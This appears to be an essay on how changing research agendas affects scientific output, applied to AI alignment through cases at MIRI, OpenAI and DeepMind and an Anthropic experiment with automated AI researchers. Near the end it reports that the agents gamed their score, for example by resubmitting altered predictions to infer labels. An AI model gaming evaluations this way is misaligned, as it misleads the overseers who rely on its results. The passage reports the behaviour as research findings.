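Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, scored 25.8 million scientific papers by how far each one had moved from its author's earlier work. The score, called the pivot, depends on the journals a paper cites. It is 0 if a new paper cites the same journals as the author's recent papers in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. For example, if a researcher's earlier references were split evenly between a physics journal and a mathematics journal, and the new paper's are split evenly between the same physics journal and a biology journal, the pivot is 0.5.

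The study counted how often papers reached the top 5 per cent by citations.

| Comparison | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 7.4% | 2.2% | 5.2 points |
| Papers by the same researcher | about 7.1% | about 3.2% | 3.9 points |

The first row compares different researchers, and those who move far from their earlier topics may have less talent or money than those who stay close to them. The second row removes lasting differences of this kind by comparing each researcher's papers with one another. This shrinks the gap by about a quarter, so most of the penalty has some other cause.

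These figures count only highly cited papers, and those also became rarer as researchers moved further from their earlier work. That weakens the case for accepting worse papers on average in return for a few outstanding ones.

Hill and colleagues found the penalty in nearly every field, at every career stage, and among more and less productive researchers. Neither larger teams nor funding removed it. This fits the claim that money can't replace part of what researchers lose when they pivot, but it doesn't show which part. The penalty has also grown over the past five decades. Papers far from a researcher's previous work were less likely to be published, and they made little use of the combinations of earlier work that specialists normally draw on.

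Inventors showed the same pattern. The further a patent was from its inventor's earlier work, the less impact it had, and large pivots also had less impact in the market. Academic prejudice against outsiders would not explain the weaker market results, though it could explain the lower citation counts.

### When events force a move

Researchers usually choose when to change topic, and those whose work is going badly have more reason to, so their later papers might have done poorly even if they had stayed. To avoid this problem, Hill and colleagues studied two kinds of event that researchers could not have planned for.

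The first was the retraction of a paper, meaning that a journal withdrew it, usually because of serious error or misconduct. The study followed 164,988 researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction and compared them with matched researchers who had not. The affected researchers moved further from their earlier work, and the impact of their papers fell.

This comparison is stronger than the previous one, but a retraction can do harm in other ways, by taking away a result the researcher needed or making others suspicious of neighbouring work. The people in the control group also had sound agendas, so the comparison can't show whether a researcher whose agenda rests on a false result does better by moving than by carrying on.

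The other event was the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew scientists from many fields to the same problem. Urgent demand raised the impact of papers on the virus, but the gain was smaller for scientists who had moved further from their earlier work, and a large pivot cancelled much of it.

The move into COVID-19 research is the part of the study that most resembles a field changing direction on alarming news. It also shows why a move can be right despite the penalty. In 2020, a fairly weak paper on the new virus may have been worth more to the world than a strong paper on a disease that could wait. Citations are not enough to show whether it was, especially in a year when thousands of new papers on one subject were citing each other.

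### Criticisms and gaps

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published one evaluation of a draft of the study in April 2025. According to Kao and Reinstein's summary (2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*), the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the method, but thought the study had explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The evaluator also raised alternative explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

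A newcomer's paper may take longer to find readers, because the people who would use it don't yet know the author. If so, counting citations for only a fixed number of years would exaggerate the gap in citations between scientists who change topic and those who don't. This could explain part of the gap, but not the lower rate of publication.

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, a study of how journals and reviewers treat papers that cross disciplines, found only modest associations, some positive and some negative. Journals that call themselves interdisciplinary gave such papers higher ratings. A paper can cross disciplines without its author having changed topic, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Still, reviewers don't seem to routinely reject unfamiliar combinations.

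Hill and colleagues measured only what happens to the new work, which is a bigger gap for the argument about serial time. When a researcher leaves an agenda halfway through, the theory they would have finished is never published, so nobody can count the citations it would have received. The study shows that newcomers to a topic start at a disadvantage, but it provides little evidence of what the old agenda lost.

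The study also scores papers one at a time. A researcher who moves once and stays makes a large pivot only at first, because later papers resemble the ones before them, while someone who moves every two years makes several. The study doesn't compare where these two careers end up, and it leaves open whether a researcher whose pivot has failed should persist in the new area or go back.

### Evidence for switching

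*Become a better you* (2021), by Tao Jia and colleagues, compared physicists with their own earlier selves, using American Physical Society records of about 300,000 papers from 1976 to 2009. According to Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*, the analysis covered more than 14,000 authors, and those who entered a new field and stuck with it tended to write more highly cited papers than before. But researchers are more likely to stay in a new field if their first papers there do well, so the study doesn't show whether persistence caused the improvement.

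*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) shows that such comparisons can mislead. It measured how often scientists entered areas unfamiliar to them. Over whole careers, those who did so more often had less impact per paper. But when the researchers compared only scientists who had performed almost equally well in their first ten years, the negative link with later performance disappeared. The "conservative adventurers" of the title enter new areas often but don't go far. Their success is compatible with the pivot penalty, which is small for small moves.

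Career stage seems to matter too. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, grouped each scientist's papers into topics by their shared references. Scientists who switched topics often in their first twelve years tended to have low output over their whole careers, while those who switched often later tended to have high output. Frequent switchers averaged fewer citations per paper at every career stage.

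Changing discipline at the start of a research career can also be a setback. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) followed people who applied for a doctorate in a different discipline from the one they had studied. Among those who enrolled, the average pivot was associated with a 10.7 per cent lower graduation hazard, the chance of graduating in a given period for someone who has not yet done so. The study found no reliable evidence that pivoters made up for this with unusually influential papers. Admissions committees had presumably turned away the least promising pivoting applicants, so the full effect is probably larger.

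Switching looks better when researchers measure originality instead of popularity. *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science* (Yang, 2025) covered 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from 1950 to 2020. It counts a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the older work it builds on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. A paper was 39 per cent more likely to be disruptive if its author's topic switching was one standard deviation higher. That would be a rise from one paper in ten to about one in seven, for example.

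*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found a similar pattern over scientists' careers. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing one of the most disruptive 5 per cent of papers fell with age, but it fell more slowly for those who ranged across fields. Late in their careers, these generalists were about as disruptive as specialists who were just starting out, though the generalists published less.

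It is unclear how reliable disruption scores are. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of whether science and other creative work have become less disruptive. Most report a decline, and the review gives the drop in topic switching that Yang found as one possible reason. Three of the review's five authors wrote the 2023 *Nature* paper that made the decline famous, and some critics think the trend comes partly from how the score treats papers with few references. Newcomers' scores could be too high for a similar reason. If an outsider cites works that specialists never use, the specialists who cite the outsider's paper will not cite those works, and the paper will look disruptive even if it replaced nothing.

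Zeng and colleagues found that scientists now switch topics more often than they used to, but Yang reached a different conclusion about the trend. They measured switching in different ways, so a claim that scientists switch too much or too little depends partly on the measure used.

In a smaller study, Sotaro Shibayama's group surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about how they spent their time during their doctorate and first research posts, and traced their publications for 15 years after the doctorate. The University of Tokyo's *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group* reports that the novelty of their work rose with time spent on their first topic up to a point, then fell. Time spent finding and framing a question helped most, and the benefit lasted more than ten years after people left the topic. Time spent producing results reduced novelty.

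On this evidence, conceptual skill carries over fairly well to a new topic. That is encouraging for an alignment theorist who has to switch topics, although the survey doesn't cover what happens to half-finished ideas.

### Exploration followed by focus

Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied the order in which people explore and settle on a line of work. A hot streak is a period in which someone produces much of their best-received work. The sample had 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. The study measured scientists' impact by citations to their work over ten years.

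They measured exploration by how evenly a person's output was spread over different topics or styles. A scientist who wrote on only one topic would score 0, and one who divided papers equally among many topics would score close to 1. To see what chance alone would produce, they repeated the measurement 1,000 times with random starting dates for the streaks.

Scientists covered more topics than expected before a hot streak and fewer than expected once it had begun. John Fenn, for example, worked on several unrelated problems in chemistry before concentrating on electrospray ionization, a way of weighing large molecules that earned him a share of the 2002 Nobel prize. His score for variety of topics fell from 0.55 to 0.25.

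A hot streak was less likely than chance to begin after exploration that was not followed by focus, or at the start of focus with no exploration before it. When focus followed exploration, the probability of a hot streak beginning was 19.2 per cent above the baseline for scientists, 20.5 per cent for artists and 13.8 per cent for film directors. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest. For scientists, a baseline of 10 per cent would rise to about 12 per cent.

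Success may also cause focus, since a scientist who makes a discovery has good reason to keep working on it. The researchers controlled for career stage and the impact of earlier work, but describe their evidence as correlational. Scientists worked in larger teams during their streaks than before them, so some of the rise may come from the extra colleagues.

One finding suggests that not every abandoned topic is a loss. The topic that scientists eventually settled on was less likely to be the one they had tried most recently, or the most cited or most popular of those they had explored. They seem to have returned to a topic they had put aside. Their earlier work on it must have left enough behind to make returning worthwhile, as a written-up stage does in the restart model.

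The finding partly supports both sides of the argument about pivots. A young researcher who tries several agendas may be preparing well for later work. Someone who keeps switching agendas whenever the news is alarming never reaches the period of focus. In this sample, exploration alone did worse than chance.

### Longer grants that tolerate failure

Researchers can stay with one line of work only if someone pays them for long enough. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. He later wrote that the funding would have ended if he had not found strong evidence for the method in time. He found it within four years, and shared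 a Nobel prize in 2007.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with this story and then tests whether easier funding terms lead to better research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints scientists for five years and usually renews them at least once. Its first review is lenient, and scientists it drops get two more years of funding while they look for another source. HHMI chooses people rather than projects, so its scientists can change course at once when something fails. A standard NIH grant typically lasted three to five years, paid for a project with defined results, and was hard to renew after a failure.

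The HHMI sample was small. It had 73 scientists appointed from 1993 to 1995, whose work was tracked to 2006, according to *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a blog account of the study by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours. HHMI picks people who are already outstanding, so the researchers compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group, and measured how each group's output changed over time.

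HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more flops, which are papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper. Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as evidence of riskier choices, but the share of papers that flopped was only slightly different from the comparison group's, and slightly lower. The increase in top papers is better evidence for their view because it is much larger than the increase in output.

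The groups differ in more than the terms of their grants. HHMI scientists may also have had more money, more prestige and better students. The study tries to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of the terms, but scientists were not randomly assigned to the two funders.

The most relevant result for pivots is that scientists with secure funding still changed topics. After their appointment, the subject keywords on HHMI scientists' papers were more likely to change than those of the comparison group, and a wider range of journals cited their work. A long grant lets people leave a line of research because it has failed, or continue it for a fourth year without results, while a shorter one can force them to move, or keep them from moving, for reasons unrelated to the research.

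### How far this applies to alignment

The size of the pivot penalty doesn't carry over to alignment, because the pivot score depends on which journals a researcher cites. Alignment researchers publish much of their work as preprints, conference papers and forum posts, and people on very different agendas cite many of the same venues. A theorist who moved to interpretability might score as a small pivot after changing almost every concept and method they use, while a neuroscientist who made the same move might score close to 1 despite keeping most of their skills.

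Citations are also a poorer guide in a small field. If a few hundred papers appear in a year, the most-cited 5 per cent is a couple of dozen, and a popular agenda can fill most of those places because more people work on it. A researcher who left an unpopular theoretical agenda for a popular one could gain citations while slowing down more important work.

The same person's work did worse after a large change of topic than after a small one, in both papers and patents, and people who changed topic often but did not move far did well. An alignment researcher who wants to change agenda therefore has some reason to look first at neighbouring ones.

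Newcomers to alignment may face a smaller penalty than the one measured in older sciences. That penalty has grown over fifty years, perhaps because newcomers to each field have more to learn, and alignment has a short literature. Wu and colleagues note that exceptions to the decline in disruptive work often come from young or fast-moving fields, and cite a study that found disruption rising in AI research after 2014.

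When alignment researchers change topic, though, the agenda they leave may suffer more than it would in a large field such as cancer biology, because fewer people remain to continue it.

The HHMI results are harder to apply to alignment because HHMI's scientists had already proved themselves. Alignment funders often have to choose among people with two or three years of work behind them, and a long grant to the wrong person wastes money, although money is the input funders can replace. HHMI scientists also typically ran groups of 10 to 25 people, so they could start a new project while part of the group finished the old one. A theorist working alone has to stop the old project to start a new one.

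## How alignment agendas have been dropped and what survived

In a handful of cases, alignment organisations have explained publicly why they stopped a line of work, and later announcements show who carried it on. Most of these explanations come from people who made the decision or lost out because of it. Publication records can't show what an abandoned agenda would have produced.

### MIRI's private research

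MIRI has changed its main focus about once every four years, going by the dates in its January strategy update (MIRI, 2024). It began in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky turned it to alignment around 2003, after deciding that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned about AI risk. It moved to agent foundations in 2013 and to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, and put policy and communications first from 2023.

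If one researcher had restarted at random that often, they would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of working for 25 years without a restart, as in the kind of run Soares described. But an organisation can change its priorities while some of its researchers continue the same work. MIRI's agent foundations team kept working through three of these changes.

The researchers on the 2017 programme wanted new foundations for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that trains today's systems. MIRI's *2018 Update* explained the programme, invited software engineers to join, and defended a new policy of keeping results private by default. MIRI feared that publishing them would help others build more capable AI.

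The programme lasted almost four years. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. This was partly because he thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he expected powerful AI. In that situation, he thought researchers were "better off giving up and pivoting" to something with a real chance.

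Soares published his warning about lost serial time less than two years later. The two positions are consistent. Someone can believe serial research time matters and still abandon a long serial project that can't finish before the deadline, because part of it is of little use to someone who needs all of it.

Soares didn't know whether his team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. If poor execution was the cause, MIRI may have dropped a sound line of research. He still had some hope for the theory, and some staff tried to rescue it while others left or moved to new experiments. MIRI continued to support the programme on a small scale in 2021 and 2022.

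Outsiders could not take over the work or judge its value because most of it was private. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he thinks secrecy slows research considerably by removing outside feedback, though some of his colleagues disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret results would ever help anyone.

### The Agent Foundations team

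MIRI's agent foundations researchers published more. In 2020, for example, Scott Garrabrant set out Cartesian frames, a way of modelling agents that does not take the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as given. The team stayed the same size while the 2017 programme wound down.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. It said that AI had advanced rapidly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time. Few organisations have cited urgency so directly as a reason for ending a line of alignment theory.

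Urgency was only part of the reason for the wider change of strategy, however. In its January update, MIRI also described an opportunity, since policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's leaders hoped that governments would agree to such a halt and so give alignment researchers more time. They therefore gave up serial time on one agenda to try to gain more for every agenda. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

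Most of MIRI's researchers forecast when human-level AI would arrive in an autumn 2023 poll. The median forecast was nine years away and the mean was 14.6. Nine years is enough for two consecutive four-year lines of research, but far too short for one of Soares's 25-year chunks. Whether the deadline justified stopping therefore depends on how long the remaining serial research would have taken, which MIRI did not estimate.

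Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the January update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, though she wanted it to support regulation more directly. A commenter objected to the update's pessimism and counted only ten to twenty people who had ever tried original approaches to the core problem, many of whom shared the same background assumptions. Slow progress by such a small and similar group is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved within ten years.

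By his own account, Demski lost months of research time to the closure. Much of his time in the first half of 2024 went into discussions about the team's future, and later into applying for grants and jobs. By August he had been out of work for over a month. But he kept his agenda, on the advice of several people inside and outside MIRI, so he could still use what he knew. He went on studying "tiling", the question of when an AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve properties that matter for safety.

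A supporter of the MIRI team had drafted an open letter against its closure, but decided after talking to the researchers that they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. Finding one took about two years. In 2026 Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Garrabrant, Demski and two others would continue research in the spirit of the MIRI team at Resolution, a non-profit that pursues several theoretical and experimental approaches to alignment and invests heavily in automating the research.

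Gillen and MIRI's leaders have much the same view of the deadline but made opposite decisions about the same agenda. Gillen writes that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay it above technical safety research. He still thinks it is worth adding to the knowledge that alignment will need.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

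OpenAI set up its Superalignment team because it thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), it gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI saw alignment as a machine-learning problem and told successful researchers from other areas that this was the time to switch.

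The team lasted just over ten months. In May 2024 its two leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. According to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the remaining staff of about 25 then learned that OpenAI was disbanding the team and reassigning them. OpenAI described the change more mildly, telling Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research (*OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit*, 2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the integration had begun weeks earlier.

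Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had specified whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year or spread over the four years. The sources disagreed about whether the shortage existed from the start or worsened after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

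Neither side said that the team stopped because time was short. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike by describing an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theorizing about future ones. The OpenAI papers listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) fit that description. They include work on detecting scheming in existing models and a joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's systems.

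The team left at least one published result that others could use. In December 2023 it reported experiments in which a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. By the end of May 2024, Leike had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", as Fortune (2024) reported, and named weak-to-strong generalisation as one of his new team's subjects, along with scalable oversight and automated alignment research.

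The loss at OpenAI was broader than one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained, and described the departures as people "individually giving up". Some may have continued elsewhere, as Leike did. The team had worked for only ten months, so there was no long line of research to interrupt, and the main loss was four years of promised chips and salaries.

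### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into readable features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method was going to help with ambitious goals later, it should already do something that simpler tools could not.

They compared ways to detect users who were asking a model for harmful help. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, then tested them on new ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, performed almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't even fit the training examples. One using about twenty features could, but did distinctly worse than the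 linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues called these results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a pivot. They also relied on negative findings from other projects. For instance, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

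The team kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, partly because they had exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that a detector could have exploited. It said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws, and admitted that fixable flaws are very hard to tell apart from fundamental ones. Its new projects, such as comparing models before and after a change in training, used much of the same knowledge. Others continued the research, including OpenAI researchers who in 2025 used sparse autoencoders to look for internal "personas" behind broad misbehaviour in models that had received narrowly harmful training.

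By the end of the year the change had become broader. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team described its pivot from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on problems that matter for the arrival of human-level AI, and called on other researchers to follow. Introducing an interview with Nanda, who leads the team, Wiblin said Nanda had concluded that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's study of a model that could notice when people were testing it, in which researchers got further by adjusting the model's internal activity than by using more complex methods.

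The team had good evidence for cutting back on sparse autoencoders and did not cite a deadline as the reason. Its wider rule, that research should show progress on measurable tasks with today's models, is riskier. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames would have had difficulty meeting it, because nobody can score a new definition of agency on such tasks. If every interpretability group adopted the rule, researchers doing slow conceptual work would have fewer groups to join, even though no particular agenda had failed.

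### Drifting away from hard problems

Researchers can also leave serial work a few at a time, without any organisation announcing a change. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the evidence people can see. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his enthusiasm and his funding. If most newcomers follow one of these two paths, the field will eventually work mostly on easy problems.

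Alice bases her decision on an honest judgement of her progress, not on a deadline. MIRI made a similar judgement on a larger scale before it turned to governance. Wentworth also describes Carol, who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier within seconds. She finds her reasons afterwards. One that he considers common is that her work only needs to help with near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. She uses short timelines to justify a move she would have made anyway.

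His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because he has found no substitute for years of technical study. He also wants them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

Wentworth assumes that most researchers behave like Bob, and says that arguing it case by case would fill hundreds of pages. One later reviewer of the essay called much of what he criticises a correct choice of tractable problems, and said he was wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training programme. Another praised his account of flinching, but thought that people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. Wentworth is himself a theorist, so he has a stake in the question.

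Ngo describes another kind of drift in *What just happened?*. Around 2018, researchers had three main proposals for scalable oversight. Christiano wanted to combine many AI systems that imitate people into a more capable one, Geoffrey Irving worked on debate, and Leike proposed using AI assistants to help people judge the work of other AIs. Training language models with human feedback was justified as a first step towards all three. Ngo writes that the next step, roughly speaking, never came. Feedback training helped turn language models into successful products, and companies kept improving it. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither went far.

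In Ngo's account, people can keep using the name "alignment" while the engineering meant to prepare for a theory replaces the theory, without anyone having to leave an agenda. He explains this mainly by motivated reasoning, prestige and an unwillingness to criticise powerful people. Short timelines were also being discussed. In 2019 Leike argued in a talk at DeepMind that human-level AI was about six years away, and Ngo now advises researchers to "panic less about short timelines". Ngo saw much of this from inside DeepMind and OpenAI, but his explanation depends on his judgment of former colleagues' motives.

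A commenter from a small research group offered a simpler reason why people leave theoretical work. In 2023 the group had several ideas that could have made AI more capable, but it did not publish them and continued its theoretical work instead. It then had trouble raising money and keeping staff.

Ngo and Wentworth disagree about which work is easy. In Wentworth's story, debate is Bob's easy option, while Ngo calls it the only approach to scalable oversight with substantive theoretical results. Ngo hasn't evaluated those results closely, and he has seen nothing so far that looks to him like a significant insight.

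### Lines that people kept up

Debate also shows that a line of research can survive changes of employer. Irving helped propose it at OpenAI in 2018, moved to DeepMind, and then joined the UK's AI Security Institute. He was one of the researchers behind the improved rules for debate in 2025. The theory took seven years to get from the first proposal to those rules, and he spent part of that time leading work on language models.

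Vanessa Kosoy published her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. She wants to use the mathematics of learning to define safe and capable agents and prove things about them. Its best-known result is infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alex Appel. Standard theory assumes that the true state of the world is among the possibilities a learner considers. Infra-Bayesianism describes a learner whose hypotheses are incomplete and who plans for the worst case those hypotheses allow. MIRI counted it among the most interesting public work it supported in 2020. When MIRI moved away from mathematical research, ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that its sister project had hired Appel and a colleague to continue the agenda.

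Wentworth has worked for several years on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds will tend to summarise the world with the same concepts. He and David Lorell have formalised part of this idea. They define a "natural latent" as a summary that accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common and that an observer could recover from almost any of the parts. They prove that one agent's natural latents must be expressible in another agent's terms under certain conditions, though real agents may not meet them.

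Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Its first report set out the problem that Alice fails to solve in Wentworth's story. Its theorists have since looked for "heuristic arguments", which would estimate how a neural network behaves from its structure when a full proof isn't feasible. The theorists assume two quantities are unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise. Ngo treats this work as separate from Christiano's earlier scheme for combining AIs, but accepts that it may have grown out of that scheme.

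These agendas have produced mostly definitions, theorems and problem statements, and little that a company could use to train a model. A defender of serial time would expect that from the early steps of a long chain of research, but an agenda that will never work could look the same for years. The agendas' survival doesn't show whether they will work either, since each had a committed leader and a willing funder, and agendas without both are the most likely to have disappeared.

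### Where urgency did the damage

| Line of work | Time before the change | Stated reasons | Was the deadline one of them? | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's private programme | Nearly 4 years | Slow progress, loss of hope | Partly | Mostly unpublished; some rescue attempts |
| MIRI's Agent Foundations team | About 10 years | Results unlikely in time | Yes | Several members continued, then regrouped |
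| OpenAI's Superalignment team | 10 months | Integration, says OpenAI; products came first, says Leike | No | Leike continued it at Anthropic |
| DeepMind's autoencoder research | Under 2 years | Simpler methods did better | No | Kept as a tool; others continued |

MIRI's private programme comes closest to supporting the claim that urgency destroys serial progress. It was conceptual work that lasted nearly four years, the deadline helped to end it, and it left little for a successor to read. But its leaders had also lost faith in the approach. If they were right, stopping saved time. Outsiders can't check whether they were right because the research was kept secret.

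The deadline played a clearer role in the closure of MIRI's Agent Foundations team. The damage was smaller because researchers who understood the agenda kept working on it after MIRI stopped funding it. Demski still lost some months, and the group went about two years without a shared organization.

The other two cases don't fit. DeepMind's researchers tested their method before they moved on, and they didn't move far. The Superalignment team, which was created out of a sense of urgency, fell apart over priorities and resources.

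None of these cases has a comparison group. Nobody can know what MIRI would have found by continuing its private research until 2026, and the agendas that people did continue are too different from MIRI's to show this. All four cases are also decisions by organisations, while the argument is mainly about individual researchers who change agenda. A theorist who does so after an alarming model release has no board or donors to inform, and seldom publishes an explanation.

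## Whether AI researchers remove the limit

OpenAI's Superalignment team dissolved before it could build its automated alignment researcher. By 2026, however, AI systems at Anthropic were doing some alignment research on their own. If such systems can also do the sequential part of the work, they might later need only days to make up a year that a researcher loses now by changing agenda.

### More copies and faster thinking

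A company with one good AI researcher can run thousands of copies of it, and may be able to run each copy faster than a person thinks. Only the extra speed shortens a chain of dependent steps. As before, the minimum time depends on the total work W, the longest chain L and the number of researchers N, but a thinking speed s, equal to 1 for a person, now divides both limits. It is the larger of

W / (N × s) and L / s

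In Soares's model, adding copies of an AI researcher raises N but does not change L / s, so four thousand copies working at human speed still need 25 years. Forty researchers who think ten times as fast need two and a half years.

Some of the extra speed comes from longer hours. A person works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, and an AI can work all 8,760, so it could finish a 25-year chain in 5.7 years without working any faster. To finish in six months, it would also have to work about eleven times as fast. Neither longer hours nor faster work shortens training runs or trials that take a fixed time, so if these make up a tenth of the chain, the whole can't take less than two and a half years.

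Copies of an AI researcher can shorten a chain of research steps by trying ideas in parallel. If a step took one person a year because only the fiftieth idea worked, fifty copies could each try one idea and finish in about a week, as long as there is a way to tell which copy succeeded. Copies are therefore most useful on outcome-gradable problems, where a program can score proposed solutions automatically and reliably.

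### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem of this kind. The problem, which the Superalignment team had studied earlier, was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Both models had to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a result of 70 per cent would score 0.5.

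Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then reached 0.97 within five more days. The agents used 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents took about as many days as the two researchers but worked far more hours. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. Nobody tested what the researchers would have scored with 800 hours, which would have taken them fifty working days. The result also can't show whether the agents compressed a long chain. The agents finished in five days, so no chain in the work took longer than that at their speed, but the problem may never have contained a long one.

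Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but posted its findings to a shared forum and saved its code where the others could use it. Sharing worked best when the system copied every finding into each agent's workspace, because the agents then saw useful results they would not have searched for. A group of nine people would struggle to read everything its members tried.

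The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of some training examples. Nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and had lower final scores, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Agents given detailed instructions to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could run a small experiment before committing to a full one.

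The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others changed a single prediction, resubmitted and used the change in score to work out the correct label. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

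The honest methods did not always work in other settings. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers tried only one simple way of reading the larger model's preferences, so the trial is weak evidence about the other methods.

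Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can improve almost any reliable score, progress depends on finding a score that measures the right thing and that agents can't game. The experiment supports this for problems like the one they chose, which Anthropic itself called "unusually well-suited to automation".

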